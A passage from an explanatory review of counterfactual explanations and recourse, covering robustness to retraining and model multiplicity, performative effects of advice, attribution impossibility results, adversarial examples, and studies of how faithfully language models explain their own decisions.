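Almost all the advice worked on the original classifiers, so the ordinary methods lost about half or more of their successes. Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR achieves its robustness without substantially increasing costs. That is hard to reconcile with the German Credit results, where ROAR's advice had about three times the cost of the alternatives, although it had a lower cost than the Wachter search on the small-business loans.

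### A different model with the same accuracy

A lender can often choose among many models with almost the same error, as the Rashomon set illustrates. These models may disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender replaces its linear formula with the small decision tree, which would approve this applicant with an income of 45 or savings of 6. Both models approve the loan if the applicant has raised income by 10 or savings by 5, but only the linear formula approves it if the applicant has instead paid off 5 of debt.

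ROAR's limits on weight changes do not cover the replacement of a formula with a tree, because a tree has no weights to compare with the formula's. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) starts from a list of competing models, which can be of different types. Given a limit on the effort the person can make, the program looks for a reachable profile that does as well as possible under whichever listed model is least favourable to it.

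The program works in rounds. It first weights all the models equally and searches the profiles the applicant can reach for the one with the lowest weighted average loss. It then gives more weight to the models with the highest loss on that profile and searches again. When the loss is convex, and so has no false minima, the average of the profiles from each round gets steadily closer to the best solution. For neural networks and trees, the average may not be a good profile even if every round finds the best one for its weights.

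Jabbari also measured how much harder recourse becomes when several models have to agree. On German Credit, with 24 linear models and a budget of 2 standard deviations, the shares of people who could get approval were:

| Requirement | Share who could meet it |
|---|---|
| One model accepts the person (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| Every model accepts the person, with a separate action for each | 64.4% |
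| Every model accepts the person after the same action | 57.2% |

Most of the drop occurs because some models require a larger change than the budget allows. Only 7.2 percentage points come from the need for one action that works for all the models. The method succeeded for 57.1 per cent of people, so it found nearly all the advice that existed. With a budget of 5, it succeeded for 99.7 per cent.

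Advice designed to hold across a finite list of models is protected only against the models on that list. When Jabbari checked the same kind of advice on 50 further linear models, the share accepted by all 50 was 35.5 per cent on German Credit. On Give Me Some Credit, that share fell from 100 per cent to 0, while a competing method, which guards against a continuous region of similar linear models, kept 99 per cent. A lender that has not yet decided how it will build its next model therefore cannot rely on a short list of candidates.

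Larger budgets narrowed the gap in success between groups in some cases and widened it in others. On Give Me Some Credit, doubling the budget cut the gap between people under 40 and older people from 36.7 to 19.6 points. On COMPAS, doubling it widened the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points.

### Missing the target by a little

An applicant told to earn 50,000 euros may end up with 49,500, which scores −0.025. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, that people trying to follow the advice may be unable to reach an exact figure.

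A probabilistic method limits how often such misses lead to another refusal. PROBE, for example, lets the person choose the acceptable failure rate. Suppose the applicant's eventual income follows a normal distribution around the target, with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros. Aiming for exactly the approval threshold of 50 fails half the time. The applicant has to aim for a rise of about 10,400 euros to limit failures to 35 per cent, and about 11,600 euros to limit them to 5 per cent. A worst-case method would instead require approval for every profile within a fixed distance of the target.

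For linear models, a large enough margin protects both against the person slightly missing the recommended profile and against small changes in the model's weights, though the two problems can require margins in different directions. For a neural network, a high score at the counterfactual may not be enough, because the score can fall steeply for slightly different profiles. Some methods therefore also require profiles close to the counterfactual to have high scores that vary little.

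### A test of robust methods on a neural network

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven of these methods by training one neural network on German Credit and another on South German Credit, its corrected version. One of the methods, RBR, estimates how the data are distributed and allows for errors in that estimate by maximising the lowest probability of approval across all the distributions it considers.

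| Method | Main concern | Valid at first | Valid under both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | Imprecise action | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| APAS | Model changes, with a probabilistic guarantee | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| ROAR | Bounded weight changes | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| CVAS | Shifts in the boundary of a linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| TReX | Other equally accurate models | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| RBR | Shifts in the data | 1.00 | 0.76 |
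| LARR | Weight changes, with a forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column gives future validity. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as the share of initially successful counterfactuals that stay valid, but the figures fit a share of everyone in a sample of 50, including people whose counterfactuals failed initially. If so, 17 of PROBE's 30 initially successful counterfactuals stayed valid (57 per cent), compared with 21 of 46 for APAS (46 per cent). ROAR, CVAS and RBR each kept about 76 per cent, so survival in this test is no reason to prefer one of the three.

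PROBE's low score is also partly due to what it was designed to do. Ahmed and colleagues set it to accept a 35 per cent failure rate when people follow its advice imprecisely, and it makes no allowance for the model being retrained.

LARR's perfect score is limited evidence that its advice will hold when people reapply. It failed for everyone on the COMPAS network, apparently because of its linear surrogate, and succeeded for 78 per cent of people on the network for Give Me Some Credit. With β at 0.5, its result also depends on the forecast it receives. The test covers only one change of data, a correction of errors, and a lender may face larger changes when economic conditions shift.

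### What robustness costs

Robust advice usually asks for more. These are the averages from Ahmed and colleagues' main tests on neural networks:

| | Wachter search | RBR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: columns changed, out of 7 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| COMPAS: distance | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Give Me Some Credit: columns changed, out of 20 | 7.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit: distance | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.58 |

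On COMPAS, ROAR's counterfactuals were about five times as far from the original inputs as those from the Wachter search, and on Give Me Some Credit they were more than nine times as far. The data columns appear to include characteristics such as sex and age group, so a person could not carry out all of the suggested changes.

ROAR can recommend changing features that barely affect the current score. An unfavourable change in a weight lowers the score more when the feature is further from zero, which is the average when features are standardised. Moving any feature towards its average therefore reduces how far the score can fall if the weights change.

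*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR's advice also held when people followed it imprecisely, but called the advice impractical. The changes ROAR recommended were up to 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method. For a neural network, the average recommended change could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset.

The trade-off between robustness and small changes does not always hold. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which several robust methods found counterfactuals that required smaller changes than those from ordinary methods. This can happen because an ordinary search on a neural network often misses the closest counterfactual.

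### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because people follow it. In the hiring example, suppose 100 applicants are active on GitHub and 80 of them are qualified. The company advises another 100 people, 10 of whom are qualified, to become more active, and they all install the tool that makes automatic commits. Now 200 applicants look equally active, but only 90 of them, or 45 per cent, are qualified. If the company requires at least a 50 per cent probability that an applicant is qualified, its refitted model will reject all 200, including the 80 skilled programmers it used to accept.

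König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if every profile x that the original model accepts is also acceptable to the best refitted model:

L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x)

Here L̂ is the original decision, and L̂ᵐ is the decision made at the same threshold by the best possible model for a mixture of old applicants and people who followed the advice. The condition has to hold for any proportions of the mixture.

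They prove that advice is performatively valid if

A ⊥ Lᵖ | Xᵖ

A is the action a person took, Xᵖ is their profile afterwards, Lᵖ is whether they are then qualified, and ⊥ means independence. The condition requires that once the company knows an applicant's new features, learning which advice they followed must not change its estimate of how likely they are to be qualified. The GitHub advice violates this condition because, among equally active applicants, 80 per cent of those who ignored the advice are qualified, compared with only 10 per cent of those who followed it.

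If there are no hidden common causes, the condition can fail only because of effect variables. These are features that the outcome influences, as programming skill influences GitHub activity. Advice to change an effect variable weakens its link to the outcome, just as the automatic commits weaken the link between GitHub activity and programming skill.

An effect variable can also cause problems even if it only helps determine who receives advice. In an example from König and colleagues, half of applicants have a degree. A hidden trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and people without one if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only those who are qualified are active.

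The model accepts everyone with a degree, because 55 per cent of graduates are qualified, and rejects inactive people without one. The people it rejects all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they take a degree, only the 18 per cent with an autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, but the model cannot distinguish these new graduates from earlier ones. Once the new graduates make up 20 per cent of the new data, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to about 43 per cent, and the refitted model rejects every graduate.

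A degree is a cause of qualification, so advice that targets only causes is not always safe. But improvement-focused recourse with a high target probability would never recommend a degree that makes only 18 per cent of people qualified. König and colleagues also prove that advice limited to causes is performatively valid if the hidden factors are drawn afresh before the person reapplies. If those factors stay the same, the advice is performatively valid for certain kinds of equations, including linear ones with additive noise.

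Researchers compared ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse in five simulated settings and one based on college admissions data, where the model predicts first-year grades. They then refitted the model on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice.

- In one nonlinear simulation, counterfactuals and causal recourse lowered the probability of a good outcome for people with a given profile by 70 to 100 per cent.
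- In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate among people who followed either kind of advice fell by nearly 80 per cent after the refit.
- With improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate did not change in any of the six settings.

König and colleagues assigned a lower cost to changing an effect than to changing a cause, which steered the other two methods towards the advice that fails. The experiments show how badly such advice can fail, but not how often real advice has this problem.

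### Accuracy over the whole population

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, ask how recourse affects the classifier's error rate before any refitting. Suppose 100 refused people each have a 10 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and all of them follow advice that takes them exactly to the decision boundary, where repayment and default are equally likely.

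| | Would repay | Would default | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, all refused | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Advice followed, chances rise to 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Advice followed, chances stay at 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 |

Fokkema and colleagues call the second row the compliant case and the third the defiant case. They prove that if the classifier is the best possible and some refused people follow the advice, the error rate rises in both cases. In a simulated population with two groups of equal size, the error rate rises from about 12 per cent to 31 per cent in the compliant case and 50 per cent in the defiant case.

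The proof for the compliant case assumes that advice stops at the boundary, that repayment and default are equally likely there, and that the two kinds of error count equally. The result also holds for a classifier that is only close to the best possible, if refused people who follow the advice are sufficiently likely to default. Advice that went past the boundary and raised everyone's chance of repaying to 95 per cent would leave 5 wrong decisions out of 100, fewer than without recourse. A safety margin can therefore protect the lender's accuracy as well as the applicant's approval, as long as the extra effort makes repayment more likely.

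Recourse can raise the error rate without doing harm. If a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it, the 50 gains and 50 losses in the compliant case cancel out, and the lender does no worse than when it refused everyone. The applicants are more likely to repay than before, although those who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. In the defiant case, the lender has 10 gains and 90 losses.

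On real datasets, Fokkema and colleagues had to simulate the outcomes with a separate model, because nobody had followed the advice. The error rate rose in most tests on the census and HELOC data, but not in all of them. With the Wachter search on census data, it rose from 21 to 30 per cent for logistic regression but fell from 15 to 5 per cent for boosted trees. On Give Me Some Credit, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell.

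A lender that expects people to follow advice can also make approval harder in advance. Suppose everyone up to 0.1 points below the threshold will improve enough to reach it. If the lender raises the threshold from 0 to 0.1, people who score between 0 and 0.1 have to improve to get a loan they would previously have received, and people below 0 are too far away to try. The lender approves the same people as it would without recourse. Their effort makes them more likely to repay in the compliant case but achieves nothing in the defiant case.

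### What a lender could promise

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that an institution must be able to approve anyone who reapplies after following its advice in full. Robust methods only make approval more likely. A lender could guarantee it by recording the terms of the advice: "If you apply within 12 months with an income of at least 50,000 euros, debt of at most 12,000 and savings of at least 2,000, we will approve the loan." This promise would hold even if the lender retrained or replaced its classifier, and a small tolerance in the figures would cover applicants who narrowly missed them.

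Before making such a promise, the lender has to check every profile the promise covers. With the linear formula, earning more than 50,000 can only help. With a boosted model, approval can disappear and return as a feature improves, so approval at one value does not guarantee approval at a better one.

If the constant moves to −1.6, the lender will have to approve some people whom its new formula places 0.1 points below the threshold. It may lose little money on them if following the advice has made them more likely to repay. If the advice only improved their scores, as automatic commits do for job applicants, the lender will have good reason to regret approving them. A lender could therefore promise approval only for actions that it has evidence will improve repayment, and present other counterfactuals only as facts about its current model.

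How long the promise should last depends on the action. An applicant might repay 5,000 euros of debt within a year but need several years to earn 10,000 more. The longer the promise lasts, the more the economy can change. For slow actions, a lender could offer a shorter guarantee and commit to sending new advice whenever it changes the model. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments in the research they surveyed, so it is unclear whether applicants would prefer an easy target that may expire or a harder one that is likely to last.

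## What a counterfactual reveals about an opaque model

When a lender says "We refused you with debt of 12, and we would have approved you with debt of 7," it reports only two outputs of its current model, one for the applicant's real details and one for an altered version. The statement can therefore be exactly true even if the model is a forest with 15,500 nodes. If the lender adds "and no smaller change would have been enough," it makes a third claim, which is much harder to check on a complex model.

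Two facts also reveal very little about a model. A single counterfactual would fail the test that Selbæk and Hammer applied to Shapley values, which was to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. How far a reader can generalise depends on what else they know. If the applicant knows that the lender uses a linear formula, the three counterfactuals "income of 50", "debt of 7" and "savings of 7" fix the entire decision boundary, because three points determine a plane. Without that knowledge, the applicant can't infer the rest of the boundary from those points.

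### True counterfactuals for parity

Suppose a model takes ten binary features and approves an applicant if the number of ones is odd. It refuses an applicant with four ones. Changing any one of the ten features makes the number odd, so this applicant has ten counterfactuals that each change a single feature. These are perfect by the usual measures, since each would get the applicant approved and no counterfactual could be closer or sparser, but none of them reveals that the decision depends on the number of ones.

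Even the complete list of ten counterfactuals does not reveal the parity model's rule, because a model that refuses only this profile and approves the other 1,023 has the same ten. If the applicant changes two features to be safe, the second model approves the application, but the parity model refuses it because the number of ones is even again.

An analyst with counterfactuals for everyone could learn more about the model's rule than an individual applicant, who sees only their own case. If changing any single feature reverses the decision for every person, the rule must be parity or its opposite, because no other rule has this property.

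A short and accurate explanation can convey almost nothing about a model's rule, and standard measures of explanation quality can fail to detect this. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, measures that give higher scores to brevity or concentration on a few features scored the damaged versions above the intact ones.

### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

The refused loan applicant is 0.5 points short. In whole thousands of euros, 21 combinations of extra income, repaid debt and extra savings would add exactly 0.5 points. All 21 are true of the model, so whoever chooses which one to report also chooses what reason for the refusal it suggests. "Income of 50" suggests that the applicant earns too little, while "savings of 7" suggests that they spend too much.

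Showing the closest counterfactual does not remove the choice, because someone has to define closeness. Huang and Grote note that it is contentious whether a sensible measure of similarity exists at all. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that explanations which single out a few features rely on assumptions that usually go unstated:

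- A change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do.
- The spread of values in the training data is enough to make different features comparable.
- The features matter only for this decision and not for the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same, makes yes-or-no decisions, and never penalises an improvement.

The third assumption is easy to overlook. An applicant might reach an income of 50 by working nights but lose a housing benefit, a loss the lender's distance measure doesn't include. Barocas and colleagues also argue that the need to select what to disclose gives decision-makers power over the people they decide about. They may abuse this power, and researchers have shown that developers can manipulate explanations to mislead auditors about what a model relies on.

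Even an honestly chosen counterfactual may not reveal a mistake. Suppose the lender has recorded a debt of 12 for someone who owes 2. The counterfactual about debt would show the wrong figure, but the equally valid one about income would not. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation. They propose letting people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals, so this applicant could ask what the model would have decided with a debt of 2. One reason for a limit is that explanations can leak information about the model or its training data.

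### Adversarial examples

A photograph has far more features than a loan application, and the closest counterfactual may change thousands of them by tiny amounts. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and the classifier's score is roughly linear near one photograph, with weights of average size 0.01. A program changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9 points, although no person would notice the difference.

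*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains a well-known adversarial image. A network labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change too faint to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

The altered photograph is also a valid counterfactual, and a very close one. With these pixel values, the network would have classified the image as "gibbon". This shows an engineer that the network is fragile, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which parts of the animal led the network to classify the original as "panda".

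The same search can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2022) uses the true label to distinguish them, since an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. Approving the loan applicant with debt of 7 may well be the right decision, but classifying the altered image of a panda as a gibbon is an error.

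In *Counterfactual explanations for misclassified images* (2023), Delaney and colleagues found in two user studies that people asked to edit misclassified images made larger and more meaningful changes than algorithms did.

### Counterfactual images from generative models

A program can find visible changes by searching the codes that a generative model turns into pictures, much as REVISE does for tables of personal data. A good generator rarely produces faint pixel noise, because its training pictures contain little of it. The search therefore has to change something the generator can produce, such as ears, fur or the background.

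The resulting picture depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier distinguishes wolves from dogs only by whether there is snow in the picture. In the generator's training pictures, snow usually appears with thick fur and upright ears, so a single number in the code controls all three. The counterfactual that turns a wolf into a dog replaces the snow with grass, thins the fur and lowers the ears. The classifier labels the new picture a dog, so the counterfactual is valid, but a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier uses the ears. Replacing only the snow in the original photograph and running the classifier again would correct this impression.

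A generator's code may also fail to represent the attributes behind a classifier's decisions, because ordinary training takes no account of the classifier. StylEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021), includes the classifier in the generator's training, which makes such omissions less likely. But if the classifier relies on patterns that people cannot see, no visible change can represent them accurately.

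### Why recourse and robustness can conflict

Any counterfactual for numerical features becomes an attribution once the person's actual values are subtracted from it. For the loan applicant, "debt of 7" becomes (0, −5, 0), meaning no change in income, 5 less debt and no change in savings. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that explanations of this form cannot always meet two reasonable requirements, recourse and robustness, at once.

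The first is recourse sensitivity. Whenever a person with features x has some way to get the result they want, the explanation φ(x) must point towards one:

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

T(x) = {y : ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, y ∈ C(x), u(x, y) ≥ τ}

- δ is the furthest the person can move from their present features.
- C(x) contains the profiles that respect any further limits on what they can change.
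- u(x, y) is the value to the person of moving from x to y, and τ is the least they would be satisfied with. For a loan, u can be the new score and τ can be 0.

This requirement is lenient. An explanation only has to give a successful direction, no matter which one, and for a person without recourse, any explanation meets the requirement.

The second requirement is robustness, which here means that φ is continuous, so people with nearly identical features get nearly identical explanations. (Advice that survives retraining is a separate matter.)

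A one-feature example shows the conflict. Suppose a lender scores people by the percentage of their available credit that they use:

score = |use − 55| − 5

It refuses everyone strictly between 50 and 60 per cent and approves everyone else. This is odd, but the boosted model that Cheon and colleagues examined also approved an applicant at high and low credit use and refused them in between. If people can change their credit use by at most 8 points, the directions that work are:

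| Current use | Direction that brings approval |
|---|---|
| Above 50 and below 52 | Down |
| 52 to 58 | Either |
| Above 58 and below 60 | Up |

The explanation has to be negative at 51 and positive at 59. If it is continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere in between. But an explanation of 0 means changing nothing, which violates recourse sensitivity because everyone in that range has recourse. Any explanation that provides recourse must therefore jump, and two people with almost the same credit use will get opposite advice.

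The conflict disappears if people can move by only 4 points, because then nobody between 54 and 56 has recourse and the explanation can pass through 0 there. It also disappears if people can move by 10 points or more, because then "use less credit" works for everyone the lender refuses.

To prove the general result, Fokkema and colleagues construct a function with the same kind of overlap for any given δ and place it along a line through feature space. The result covers every measure of value that depends only on the model's old and new outputs, apart from trivial cases such as a person who is already satisfied. It holds whether people can change every feature, change only a limited number, or move only in certain directions. In each case, there is at least one continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

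The theorem does not imply that this happens for every model. If the accepted profiles form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted profiles, each refused person has a single closest accepted profile. That profile shifts gradually as the person's details change, so the closest counterfactual meets both requirements. The linear loan model is an example.

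When the accepted profiles surround the refused ones, two very similar people can have very different closest counterfactuals. Suppose a model with two features refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1. For someone 0.01 to the right of the centre, the closest counterfactual is at the right edge of the circle, and for someone 0.01 to the left, it is at the left edge. These people are 0.02 apart, but their counterfactuals are 2 apart. Exact ties, where a person has more than one closest counterfactual, occupy no area, as Fokkema and colleagues note, but everyone near a tie has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. They expect such conflicts in most non-trivial models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks, though they do not measure how many people are affected.

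An attribution method that is always continuous must sometimes fail to provide recourse. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the model's gradient over slightly altered inputs. For the function x², its attribution is 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, although moving in either direction would increase x². Fokkema and colleagues tested an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, SmoothGrad gave every pixel a value of 0, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive value. The check would have accepted the picture with a darker background, but none of these explanations showed that.

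Fokkema and colleagues would prioritise recourse over robustness. They also suggest returning several options instead of one. In the credit example, the lender could tell everyone it refuses that it approves people whose credit use is at most 50 per cent or at least 60 per cent. People with similar credit use would then get the same explanation, and each could choose the nearer target.

### Counterfactuals for text

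Every change to a text is visible, but the number of possible rewrites is enormous. Some programs replace keywords, such as "terrible" with "great" in a film review, and test whether the classifier's answer changes. Others, such as Polyjuice, an early example, use a separate language model to write candidates. The results still need checking for plausibility, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, warns that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit.

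If the model under study is a language model, a user can ask it how the text would have had to differ to get a different decision. This requires no search and no access to the model's gradients. Researchers test the answer by submitting the altered text in a new conversation and checking whether the model's decision changes.

In ordinary text, nobody can tell whether a smaller edit would have changed the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by describing small tables in words. One task was to judge whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. The researchers asked each model about all 1,600 combinations, which gave them its complete decision boundary. The other two tasks concerned income and heart disease.

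They then asked the model for a counterfactual for every case and looked up whether it worked. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. With four features and a range of 1 to 5 bedrooms, adding one bedroom is a distance of 1/4 divided by 4, or 0.0625. The excess distance is how much further the model's counterfactual was from the original case than the closest counterfactual that would have worked.

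Each model received two kinds of request. One simply asked for altered data that would change its answer. The other asked for the smallest such change and explained the distance measure. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Task | Valid, simple request | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
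| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With the simple request, the counterfactuals nearly always changed the model's prediction, but they altered the input much more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the data in 46 per cent of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The model does predict that such a house would cost more than $1.5 million, but the user can't learn from this where its prediction changes.

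When the request was for the smallest change, most counterfactuals stopped short of the boundary, so they were false. The low excess distances in the last column cover only the successes, which tended to be cases already close to the boundary. On average, the models found an exact closest counterfactual 15 per cent of the time with this request, compared with 3 per cent with the simple one.

Mayne and colleagues found that arithmetic was not the main obstacle for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses at least 98 per cent of the time. An unstable boundary was not the main obstacle either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the altered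 case. Telling it to make this prediction raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven openly available models on real text and school mathematics. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of sweets, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, so the answer is 16. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22. When given the new problem, it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked.

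On the mathematics problems, validity ranged from 0 to 13 per cent. On short film reviews, six of the seven models reached at least 84 per cent, but with edit distances of 42 to 76 per cent of the text's length. Validity changed greatly when the earlier conversation was left visible during the check. For Gemma 2 27B, it rose from 6 to 85 per cent on the mathematics problems, apparently because the conversation contained the answer the model was supposed to give. A user who checks a counterfactual in the same conversation can therefore get false confirmation.

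### Model size and newer models

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, the larger model in a family produced valid counterfactuals more often than the smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons, and less often in five. They nevertheless write that smaller models produced valid counterfactuals more often.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a much clearer effect of model size. They tested ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the request was simple and the text was a film review, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose from 3 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 82 per cent for the largest, and from 17 to 94 per cent for the Qwen models. Each doubling in size went with an increase of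 about 12 percentage points.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to name the decisive words first and then change only those, which made the edits overlap more with words that people had marked as important. They report that this method made the counterfactuals less faithful, but that depends on which method it is compared with. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 63 per cent of its edits changed the answer, compared with 62 per cent for the simple request and 65 per cent when the model could see its original answer while writing. For the two largest Qwen models, it did worse than the simple request on both tasks. So edits that look more sensible to people are no more certain to reflect what the model does.

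The newest models in these three studies date from April 2025, so current ones may do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but with free-form explanations instead of counterfactuals. Another language model saw a model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

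gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 per cent, so their explanations carried information about how they would answer other cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found, with both people and language models as judges, that the size of such a benefit depends partly on the cases chosen for the test.

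Some explanations were worse than none. For 7.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's explanations and 6.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's, all five models that tried to predict the model's answer got it wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The second answer revealed a dependence on gender that the explanation had left out. However, each model answered each case only once, so chance could account for some such reversals.

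### From single edits to tested patterns

A series of counterfactuals can support a more general explanation than a single one can. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this process. One language model finds an unexpected behaviour in another, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. It collects several answers to each version because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary.

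In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The code called its two parameters "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. In a first counterfactual, the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Further edits showed that "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Together, these counterfactuals support the explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the calculation. We can use that explanation to predict what will happen with names nobody has tried.

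An explanation of why an edit changes a model's behaviour goes beyond the tested facts, so it can be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly incorrect and use only the measured results of the edits to judge other methods. They gave a language model three tools for reading a network's internal values, including sparse autoencoders, and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools often identified both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

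Training models on the results of these experiments helped more. They became substantially better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt absent from their training. A user with access to the model can still get a more reliable answer by making the edit and running the model several times. A complete investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars.

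## How people judge and use counterfactual explanations

Search methods optimise proximity, sparsity and plausibility because a program can compute them. Each is a proxy for something a person might want, such as less effort or simpler advice. To find out whether these proxies are good, researchers have to ask people for their opinions or observe how they use the explanations.

### Ratings compared with automated metrics

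For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people online to rate 85 counterfactuals. Thirty changed a prediction of whether a mushroom was poisonous, 30 changed a person's predicted obesity level and 25 changed a prediction of heart disease. Each participant saw 12 of them as tables that highlighted the changed features. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers tended to agree, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

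They then computed seven metrics for the same counterfactuals. Four were sparsity, proximity, distance from the training data, and diversity, which here means how unrelated the changed features are to one another. The other three were:

- the oracle score, which is high if a second classifier also predicts the new class
- the trust score, which is high if the counterfactual is much closer to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class
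- completeness, the share of the largest feature attributions that belongs to the changed features.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results also differed between datasets. For the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, diversity and distance from the training data correlated with several ratings at −0.38 to −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for this dataset. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for more comprehensive explanations. They found no significant correlations for heart disease.

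The directions of these preferences are uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it before computing the correlations. If the researchers did not reverse it, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms. Either way, no metric correlated consistently with the ratings across the three datasets.

Several weak metrics might still predict ratings well together, so the researchers tried all 127 combinations with five types of model. They measured success by R² on counterfactuals held out of training. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value means worse than that. Additive models often failed to converge, and the other four types had average R² values between −1.87 (XGBoost) and −0.47 (random forests). The paper gives one detailed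 example, predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, in which the best random forest used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

These failures are partly due to the small number of counterfactuals. With 25 or 30 per dataset, each model learned from 20 to 24 examples, which is very few for up to seven inputs. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within one dataset. They would have needed about 89 counterfactuals per dataset to have the same chance of detecting a relationship in which seven metrics together explain 15 per cent of the variation. The study is therefore good evidence against using any of these metrics as a close substitute for human judgement, but the metrics could still be modestly related to it.

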